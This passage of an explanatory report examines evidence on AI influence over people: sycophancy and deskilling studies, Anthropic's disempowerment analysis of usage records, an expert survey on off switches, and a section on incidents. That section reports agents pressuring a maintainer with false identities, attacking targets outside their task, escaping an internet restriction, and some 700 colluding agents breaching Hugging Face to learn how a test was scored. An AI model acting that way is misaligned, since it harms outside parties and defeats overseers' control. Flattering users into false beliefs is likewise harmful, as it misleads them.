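Jakesch and colleagues point out that a model's output can favor certain opinions without anyone intending it to persuade people. Their experiment shows the effects of such a slant but can't show one arising by accident, because they deliberately gave the model a strong one.

Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports a set of experiments in which participants saw 12 faces and judged whether more of them looked sad or happy. The AI had learned the task from earlier participants, whose answers leaned slightly towards "sad", and its own answers leaned further that way. New participants gave their answer, saw the AI's and could then change theirs, 300 times. They switched in about 33 percent of the cases where the AI disagreed with them and in almost none where it agreed. Working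 with the AI also made their own judgements more biased. The AI had amplified a small human bias and passed it on to new people, although nobody intended this.

People can also keep making an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, researchers at the University of Deusto in Spain had participants sort images in a simulated medical diagnosis, with advice from a made-up AI whose mistakes followed a consistent pattern. People who had worked with the advice kept making the same kind of mistake without it.

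In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss Joe Biden and Donald Trump with one of three language models. Nobody had told the models to favour either man, but the models leaned towards Biden, and by the end the voters did too, on average. This influence isn't evidence that the models had a goal, because a model can pass on a leaning from its training without trying to persuade anyone.

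### Assistants that take the user's side

Sycophancy can also arise without anyone asking for it, through training on people's ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common it was in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. On average, the models approved of what a user had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did.

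One test gave AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post chosen, readers had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them. Companies have since replaced most of these models, and the newer ones may flatter users more or less than these did.

The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans to see how such answers affect people. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. Some talked to a version set to side with the user about as often as commercial assistants do, and others talked to a version set to disapprove.

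In the discussions of real quarrels, people who used the flattering version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right, on a scale from 1 to 7, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise put things right. The effects were larger for imagined quarrels, at up to 2 points and 1.5 points respectively. When people wrote to the other person in the quarrel, three quarters of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had met with approval.

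Participants rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the assistant more, and rated themselves 13 percent more likely to use it again. Some described it as "objective" or "fair". In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, the researchers told half the participants that a person had written the reply. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it swayed them just as much.

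The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the difference between them. The disapproving AI may have caused some of it. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies, but found that people often read them as agreement.

It is also unclear how many people with real quarrels were misled by the flattery, because some of them may have been right. In an earlier version of the paper (2025), the researchers explain that they steered participants towards minor and ambiguous conflicts so that the conversation could change their minds. The imagined quarrels don't have this problem because readers of a Reddit forum had already given a verdict, although those readers could be wrong too.

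Even so, the audit and the experiments together bear on the question of control. The audit found that ordinary assistants flattered people without any researcher telling them to, and the experiments found that flattery at about that level changes how people judge their own behaviour. These findings make the case of the man who didn't ring his brother seem realistic. He may rate the conversation highly, but his brother, who gets no apology, wasn't in the chat and can't rate it.

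### Learning with AI's help

AI can also change what people are able to do. Someone who can no longer solve an equation or find a bug in a program without AI depends on it, even if it has never changed her opinions.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils in mathematics lessons. The trial took place at a large Turkish high school and covered about fifty classes and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils did their practice problems without AI. Others used a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, similar to ChatGPT, which would solve a problem if they asked. A third group used a tutor built on the same model that gave hints but not the answer. Afterwards everyone took an exam without AI.

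During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher than pupils without AI, and pupils with the guarded tutor scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, the plain-chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than pupils who had never had AI, which is like getting about 50 marks instead of 60. The guarded tutor removed most of this harm, but KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that its users did only about as well on the exam as pupils who had practised alone.

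The pupils who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails, generative AI can harm education*. This slows Nielsen's safety loop, because pupils who see good practice scores have little reason to suspect a fault.

A defender of the technology can fairly say that the harm came from a product not designed for teaching, and that a few instructions to the same model removed most of it. Other trials give stronger grounds for optimism. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment in which 274 people practised mathematics with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no help. Those given ChatGPT's hints improved by 17 percent, and those without help by about 2 percent. People given human hints improved slightly less than those given ChatGPT's, but the difference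 could be due to chance. ChatGPT can produce good hints cheaply, which matters for a school that can't afford tutors.

In 2025, Greg Kestin and colleagues at Harvard built an AI tutor for a physics course of 194 students and compared it with a well-taught class in which the students worked through problems together. Students learned about twice as much from the tutor, in less time. The trial covered only two lessons, and the designers had built the tutor with great care, giving it step-by-step solutions to keep it from making mistakes. The result suggests that a carefully designed tutor can help students a great deal, but the plain chatbot that the Turkish pupils used is closer to what most pupils have on their phones.

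#### Programmers learning something new

Programmers need coding skills to check AI's work. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (January 2026) describes an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin with 52 software engineers, most of them junior. The engineers used the programming language Python every week but had never used Trio, a collection of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. All of them had to build two features with Trio, and they knew a quiz would follow. Half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code at any time.

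The engineers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the others 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. Engineers without AI had run into more errors during the task, and Shen and Tamkin think they learned from fixing them. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, but the groups were so small that this difference could be chance.

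Scores varied widely among people who used the AI. The researchers watched screen recordings and found that people who let the AI write all their code, or kept asking it to find their mistakes, scored under 40 percent on average. People who asked it to explain things scored 65 percent or more. Seven engineers asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, and they were the second-fastest group. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may simply have been more curious or more able. The results therefore don't establish that anyone can avoid the harm by asking better questions.

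The Trio experiment suggests a problem with the supervising jobs that Narayanan and Kapoor foresee, because the skill that suffered most was the one supervisors need to spot errors in AI-written code. If junior engineers learn their trade by delegating it to AI, a company could still have people in charge ten years later who can't tell when to overrule the AI. This would be displacement caused by AI's influence on its users. That conclusion extrapolates a long way from 52 people and one quiz, and Anthropic says the experiment doesn't settle whether the quiz predicts lasting skill.

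The assistant in the experiment only answered questions in a side panel. Anthropic expects agents that carry out whole programming tasks to have a larger effect. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that such agents make programmers more productive but leave them understanding the code less well.

At least one trial has found no loss of skill. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023) gave some of 69 beginners, aged 10 to 17, an AI that turned written descriptions into Python code. Those with the AI completed more of their tasks and did no worse when they later wrote code by hand. The researchers think it helped that many learners read and changed the AI's code, which is a common way to teach programming. Learners who already knew more benefited more, probably because they could understand the code.

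These results may differ from the ones from Turkey because the learners still had to think for themselves. A child adapting a piece of code has to work out what each line is for, while a pupil can copy the answer to an equation without working anything out. This would explain why the guarded tutor did no harm and why the engineers who asked for explanations did well. It is a guess that fits several experiments, but none of them tested it directly.

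An optimist might add that people have always let skills go when a machine took over the work. That argument is good when the machine is reliable and its user doesn't have to check its work, as with drivers who never learned to shoe a horse, but it is less reassuring for an engineer whose job is to find the machine's mistakes.

### From the experiment to ordinary life

Most of these results come from participants reporting their own opinions, and they may give the answers they think the researchers want. The experimenters took some precautions. Jakesch and colleagues, for example, did not ask their main question about social media immediately after the writing task, to make its purpose less obvious. Charitable donations and exam marks are harder to fake. Cheng and colleagues, however, measured people's intentions but did not check whether they later apologised or went back to the assistant.

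Payment is a bigger difference from ordinary life. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, which gave them a reason to stay for a 14-minute argument about policy. Someone who wasn't being paid could close the window after the first message. A political campaign would have to reach people and then hold their attention, and the researchers accept that both are hard to do at scale. AI's effect on an election could therefore be small even if each completed conversation is highly persuasive. This objection applies less to chat assistants and autocomplete, which people choose to use for hours.

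The effects of persuasion also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants the policy questions again, and 2,782 people answered, most of them about ten months after their conversation. AI had originally moved their answers by 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained. Human persuaders had moved answers by 7.3 points, of which 0.4 remained, too little to distinguish from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received another pound four and a half months later, and by then neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected how much they gave.

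How reassuring this is depends on what the persuasion is for. Someone who wants to change a country's view of immigration needs the effect to last, but someone who wants a vote tomorrow or a donation now does not. The 1.9 points are also evidence that participants were not merely trying to please the researchers, since few people would keep that up for ten months.

The main limitation is that most of these experiments gave people a single short session with the AI, whereas many users talk to the same assistant every day. Regular conversations might renew an effect before it faded, or people might get used to the assistant's arguments and stop listening. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research. It matters most for the worry about systems that benefit from changing what their users want. An experiment that stopped after Maya's first evening with the video app would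 have missed the change in her tastes.

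## Records of everyday use and reports of incidents

AI companies keep records of how people use their systems in everyday life. These records are better than experiments at showing how often something happens but worse at showing why, because people choose when to ask an AI for help, and those who ask may differ from those who don't.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant on its consumer website, Claude.ai, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in a given situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values.

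One example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might lead her to believe that the land is poor scrub when endangered species live there. It might persuade her that jobs matter more than wildlife, although that isn't what she values. Or she might know the facts and what she values but be short of time, so she has the AI write her public comment, and the comment misstates her position.

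Under this definition, a sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars because he has GPS is not disempowered, and neither is a patient who follows good advice from her doctor. A person can also count as disempowered whether or not anyone else has gained power. So the study measures influence on users and can't show whether institutions have stopped needing people.

Transcripts rarely show what a person's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare it to the potential created when a doctor controls a patient's treatment and much of what she believes about her illness. The patient is disempowered only if the doctor acts against what she considers her interests. The researchers counted disempowerment as actual when the conversation contained signs of it, such as a user's regret or an action based on a false belief.

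| What could go wrong | A severe example | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Delegated value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Delegated actions that depend on values | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

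No researcher read the conversations. A small language model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on each measure as none, mild, moderate or severe. Software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, which protected users' privacy.

The most common severe problem, the potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, or roughly 1,140 of the 1.5 million. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 like this daily. This assumes that other assistants and their users are like Claude and its users. The figure is also a count of conversations, not people, so someone who returns five times in a day with the same theory is counted five times.

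The rate varied widely by subject. About 8 percent of conversations with Claude about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, as did about 5 percent of those about health. In software development, which made up about 40 percent of use, the rate was under 1 percent.

#### What people asked for

In these conversations, the AI more often confirmed users' suspicions than made up facts, which it seldom did. A user would say, for example, that colleagues were watching him, and the AI would reply with words like "CONFIRMED". He would then come back with a larger suspicion. Other users asked whether they were in the wrong, and the AI called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". Others asked what to write to someone they were attracted to, and the AI gave them the exact wording, the emojis and advice to wait three or four hours before sending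 it.

Some people acted on beliefs the AI had confirmed. They ended relationships, moved away or confronted people they thought were conspirators, and most of them kept their beliefs afterward. People who had sent the AI's messages to partners or relatives were more likely to notice that something had gone wrong, and made comments such as "it wasn't me".

A man who asks whether his colleagues are watching him presumably wants to know the answer as well as to be agreed with, and automatic agreement can't tell him. A defender of the technology could say that he was in charge throughout because he wanted agreement and got it, but that ignores his wish to know. It is also unlikely that anyone at Anthropic wanted him to believe he was being watched. This is an example from ordinary use of the case described at the start of the report, in which an AI steers a person on nobody's behalf.

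About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis. The more vulnerable a user seemed, the more often the researchers found potential disempowerment. They found similar patterns among users who were attached to the AI, depended on it or treated it as an authority. These correlations don't show that the AI made users vulnerable, since people may turn to an AI because they are already lonely.

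In the most extreme cases of deference, users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. But the classifier did not always distinguish users who deferred to the AI from users who commanded it. Among the 539 conversations that the researchers sorted by the kind of authority involved, users in the second-largest group had made the AI call them "Master".

#### How reliable the figures are

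The researchers compared Claude's ratings with people's ratings of the same conversations, and more than 95 percent were within one level of the human rating. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because with only four levels, two random guesses would be within one level of each other 10 times in 16. A classifier could also confuse moderate with severe quite often and still pass this test, and the headline figures depend on the boundary between those two levels.

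Errors matter more when the thing being counted is rare. If the classifier wrongly rated 1 ordinary conversation in 5,000 as severe, a sample of 1.5 million would include about 300 false cases, more than a quarter of the 1,140 counted. Other errors make the count too low. The first filter lost about a tenth of the conversations that had at least moderate ratings, and people who regret a message may never return to the chat to say so. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably lower bounds.

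A transcript also can't show whether a belief is false. When the AI calls a man abusive, it may be right. Someone who sends a message exactly as the AI wrote it may do so because it matches what she meant. The researchers saw each conversation on its own, so they could not follow a user from one day to the next and detect a change in tastes like Maya's.

Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which has an interest in low figures. The other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so one might expect them to look for high ones. The rates so far describe a single product in a single week, but the researchers have published their instructions to the classifier, and other companies could use them on their own records.

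### Approval ratings and the rise during 2025

Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, on any of the three measures, received a thumbs up more often than average. Participants in the randomised studies of sycophancy also preferred flattering answers, but Claude's users were unpaid and asked their own questions.

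Ratings were also above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted against their own values. This is probably because people who regret sending a message know that something went wrong, while people who have come to believe in a conspiracy think they have learned something. A company that relied on these ratings would notice the regretted messages but mistake the false beliefs for successes.

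This doesn't prove that people preferred the worrying answers. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply.

The researchers then tested whether training could pass this preference on to the assistant through the preference model, the program that scores answers the way people would. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into a disempowering answer, kept the 360 that seemed most likely to succeed, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. For each prompt, they drew several answers at random, kept the one with the highest score, and checked whether it was disempowering. Drawing more answers gives the preference model more influence over which one is kept.

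Suppose half of all answers are disempowering and the preference model always scores them above the rest. The top-scoring answer will then be disempowering 75% of the time when researchers draw two answers, and about 97% of the time when they draw five. If the scores don't depend on whether an answer is disempowering, the share stays at half however many answers they draw.

With a standard Anthropic preference model, trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, the share hardly changed. This is better than expected from the thumbs-up ratings, and it suggests that a company can keep users' preference for agreement from dominating the training. But a preference model that neither rewards nor penalizes disempowerment won't train it out of an assistant. The prompts were also artificial, and the program that judged the answers was inconsistent. It sometimes judged identical advice differently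 because one version added a phrase like "but you know best".

In the rated conversations, the potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025, but its rate stayed below 10 percent. Anthropic had released the models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May, but the increase took several months, so the release can't fully explain it. A shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics.

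The rate could have risen without anything getting worse. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a week and 30 of them, or 3 percent, are worrying. If better models give people fewer mistakes to complain about, users might rate only 600 conversations, and the same 30 would make up 5 percent. People may also have become more willing to tell an AI about their troubles. Sharma and colleagues say they can't separate these explanations. Signs of actual disempowerment also rose in the summer but fell towards the end of the year.

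### How often people hand over whole tasks

People also lose some control if they stop making the small decisions in their work. Anthropic tracks this in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated when the user hands over a task with little or no further input, as in "translate this document". It calls the rest augmentation, where the user learns from Claude, checks something or works on the task with it.

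For a time, people seemed to be handing over more work to AI. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of conversations in which users simply told Claude to do a task rose from 27 to 39 percent in eight months. That trend did not continue on Claude.ai, where collaborative use made up 52 percent of conversations in November 2025 and 53 percent the following February, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

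Some delegation had moved off the chat website as programmers shifted their work to products that let Claude act on its own for longer. Companies can also connect Claude directly to their own software, and in September 2025 Anthropic classed 77 percent of this business use as automated, compared with about 50 percent on the website. Delegation can therefore grow overall even if the website figure stays stable.

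The June report shows that how much people leave to Claude varies with the product. When people wrote a blog post in Claude's chat or office products, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, which is made for programmers, the median session that produced a blog post had one human prompt. Claude Code's users more often choose a stronger model, but they left more to Claude even when the model was the same. So a company can affect how much people decide for themselves by changing the product around the model, perhaps without anyone thinking of it as a decision about control.

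The evidence from OpenAI's records is also mixed. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues reported in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) that about 49 percent of messages asked for information or advice, while 40 percent asked ChatGPT to produce something. Users who ask for advice still make the final decision, but the conversations about relationships show that this can leave them with very little control.

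The March edition of the index from Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely than newer users to hand over whole tasks to Claude, and more likely to work on them together with it. This gives optimists some support, because long-standing users should delegate the most if using AI gradually makes people give up control. However, early users may have been different from the start, and people who disliked the results may have left.

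For the June report, Anthropic also surveyed about 9,700 users and linked their answers to their usage records. Sixty-eight percent said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated most said so about as often as the others. This is weak evidence about skill, because the Turkish pupils who used a chatbot overestimated how much they had learned. Anthropic says the answers don't rule out that skills are eroding.

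#### Supervising more than anyone can read

Anthropic's experience may indicate where heavy delegation to AI leads. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the AI agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Employees produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts. But even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

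Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that people's work would increasingly consist of supervising AI, and this is happening at Anthropic. Setting up, directing and monitoring AI rose from 10 percent of employees' AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 percent the next spring, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person to reply.

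This waiting can be read as evidence that people still make the decisions, since the work stops until they do. It can also be read as a measure of how much time a company could save by letting the agents go ahead. Like the haulage firms with their dispatchers, a firm that keeps the pause loses time that a competitor may not lose.

Anthropic has also been hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff, down from 27 to 9 percent according to Business Today. If beginners once learned to judge code by writing it, the company will have to train its future supervisors in some other way. This evidence comes from a company that makes and sells the AI, employs many programmers and is unusually keen to use it. Wilmers and colleagues present it as a possible early sign of what will happen at other firms, but a hospital or a bakery may never work this way.

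### Doctors before and after AI

Some hospital records also show how well doctors do without AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before these programs were introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews these results.

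Chance alone would rarely produce a fall this large, but the true change could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but chance could explain that drop. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change.

The doctors may have got used to letting the program look for them. Zhou cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled over less of the picture when the program was on. The Polish researchers believe the doctors' behaviour really changed. They told The Hospitalist they had expected at most a small effect in such experienced doctors.

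Other explanations are possible because nobody assigned the two periods at random. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. Busier doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Zhou adds that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking for growths, which affects how many they find.

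The patients differed as well. The share of men rose from 38 to 45 percent, which makes the result more convincing, because men have adenomas more often than women and the detection rate should therefore have risen. On the other hand, the rate fell most at the centres where it had been highest. This surprised the researchers, but it would be expected if chance had raised those centres' rates in the three months beforehand.

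A Norwegian trial is more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
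|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the only change that was clearly more than chance was the less experienced doctors' improvement while they had the AI. Neither group was detectably worse at the end than at the start.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured how they did without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have paid the program little attention, since they did no better with it than without it, and this would make them unlikely to lose skill from using it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical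 reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of skill loss in doctors, the Polish one.

An optimist will also consider how patients fare when doctors use the AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of examinations with AI and 36.7 percent without. If the AI is nearly always available, this benefit could outweigh a small loss of unaided skill.

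Allan Tucker of Brunel University told the Science Media Centre that doctors may feel it is safer to agree with an AI, because anyone who overrules it and turns out to be wrong has to defend the decision. A doctor could stop using her skill for that reason even if she had lost none of it.

### When AI systems did what nobody wanted

Usage records are a poor way to learn about rare failures, which tend to become known one at a time. In one well-known case, OpenAI released an update on 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users so heavily that the company began to withdraw the update three days later.

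In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the part of the training that limited flattery. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. But users in a trial liked it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it released the model.

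The company had fallen into the trap that Claude's approval ratings suggest. It got out quickly because the flattery was so absurd that users soon shared examples online. A model that flattered people half as much might have stayed in use for a long time.

Other failures involved agents, which can take actions as well as write answers. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on 122 test runs. In one, an agent used false identities to pressure the maintainer of a piece of software, but the maintainer refused. If the agent chose this method itself, its behavior goes further than anything in the persuasion experiments, where researchers had told the AI whom to persuade and of what. The case also shows that one person who can refuse can be an effective safeguard.

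The institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with the company's filters against cyber-attacks switched off. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that the model attacked targets outside its task, without being asked, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates do not apply to the product that customers use, which has its filters on, but they are a reason to doubt that such behaviour will fade as models improve.

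#### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

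This is plainly unrequested action. Like Clark's boat, the agents were pursuing a good score, not power over anyone, but the boat could only damage a simulated harbour. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests since April, Anadolu Agency reported.

Someone who trusts the historical record can point out that these are a handful of cases among billions of conversations. Most happened in tests, which are meant to find faults before customers do. The companies stopped the systems and published what had happened. GPT-4o's flattery lasted a few days, whereas leaded petrol stayed on sale in the United States for seven decades after the first public warnings.

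A more worried reader will look at how the failures came to light. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. Anthropic's disclosure came more than three months after the earliest faulty test. Lists of incidents include only those that somebody noticed. Four known cases would imply about eight in all if people notice half of incidents, and about forty if they notice a tenth.

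Investigators could estimate how many break-ins went unrecorded if victims and companies searched separately. Suppose victims reported ten break-ins, a company found ten in its own records, and five were on both lists. The company would have found half of the victims' cases, so its ten would probably be half of the total. The estimated total would then be 20, with five on neither list. This works only if the two searches are independent, and an agent that hid a break-in from one search would probably hide it from the other too.

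The known incidents are better evidence that people can stop a misbehaving system than that they will notice the misbehaviour in time. They support the optimist's view when failures are conspicuous, but less so when a system causes harm quietly, as with the false beliefs that users rated highly.

#### The pauses that followed

Besides fixing individual faults, the companies paused some of their training and testing. In August OpenAI put a two-week pause on the reward-based training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said that month that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended its riskier training tasks for several weeks. Pauses like these cost money and give competitors time to catch up, so they are reasonable evidence that a company will sometimes put safety first.

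On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI's largest run had been free to go ahead, an agent in a training run got round a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. The Associated Press also linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had better safeguards.

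Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given in internal tests. The company found the fault itself and acted before the public had the model, as Nielsen's safety loop requires. But the decision was voluntary, and it depended on the tests being good enough to reveal the fault.

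## What AI experts say in surveys

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a training run when an AI agent got around its internet restrictions. AI experts disagree about whether people will always be able to stop AI systems in this way. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) asked 111 of them about this and eight other common claims about AI. Such a survey can show what experts believe and which of their beliefs go together, but not who is right, because most of the questions concern systems that nobody has built yet.

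### Tools, agents and the off switch

Field took the survey's statements from transcripts of interviews in which 42 AI experts responded to arguments that AI could endanger humanity. He then emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the survey, artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The last three columns give each group's average rating.

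| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
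| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Field finds two outlooks in the answers, which he calls AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent". In the first, people who thought future AIs would be tools without goals also tended to think that we could always turn them off and that the risk of catastrophe is overstated. In the second, people who expected AIs to develop drives of their own also tended to believe that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. People who thought we should build AGI soon rated the claim that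 we could always turn AIs off at 3.4 on average, and those who thought we should never build it rated the claim at 1.8.

These outlooks are clusters of beliefs, and many experts don't fit neatly into either. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. If, as in the table, 77 percent think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent think such risks are overstated, at least 20 percent think both, although Field puts the two beliefs in opposite outlooks. The beliefs are compatible, since a danger can be real even if newspapers exaggerate it.

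The three groups hardly differed on whether AI would develop self-preservation drives, but they differed sharply on whether people could always turn it off. Academics leaned slightly towards expecting such drives. They were close to neutral on the claim that people could always turn an AI off, which safety researchers firmly rejected. This suggests that the groups disagree mainly about whether people could still correct an AI that had such drives.

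Expectations about timing may explain part of the difference. Academics were more doubtful than safety researchers that existing methods could produce AGI, and more inclined to think it too far away to worry about. An academic might expect AIs to protect themselves in a hundred years and still be confident that she could switch off anything her university runs today. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. These researchers also tended to treat the matter as one of time, expecting AI to turn gradually from an assistant or tool into an autonomous developer of AI, but they disagreed about what would happen after that. The academics among them were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading companies.

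People can also doubt the off switch for different reasons. One person may fear that an AI will resist, for example by copying itself to another company's computers. Another may imagine a hospital that has let an AI run its pharmacy for ten years and has no one left who could do the job. The hospital could easily turn the AI off, but its patients would go without medicine. That would be displacement, which doesn't require the AI to have any drives. Field's statement doesn't separate these two reasons.

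#### How much weight the answers can bear

The survey probably included only seven safety researchers, since all their averages are multiples of one seventh (1.29 is 9/7). If so, none of them agreed that we can always turn AIs off, because their ratings add up to 9, while even one 4 and six 1s would make 10. Chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap between them and the academics on this question. But chance could easily move an average of seven ratings by 0.4, so the groups may differ more about self-preservation drives than these figures suggest.

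Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship in Cambridge, which also supported Field's work, and other safety researchers may think differently. About 10 percent of the people he emailed took part, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. Participants answered before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which may have changed some minds about how easy it is to stop an AI in time.

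### Whether unfamiliarity explains low concern

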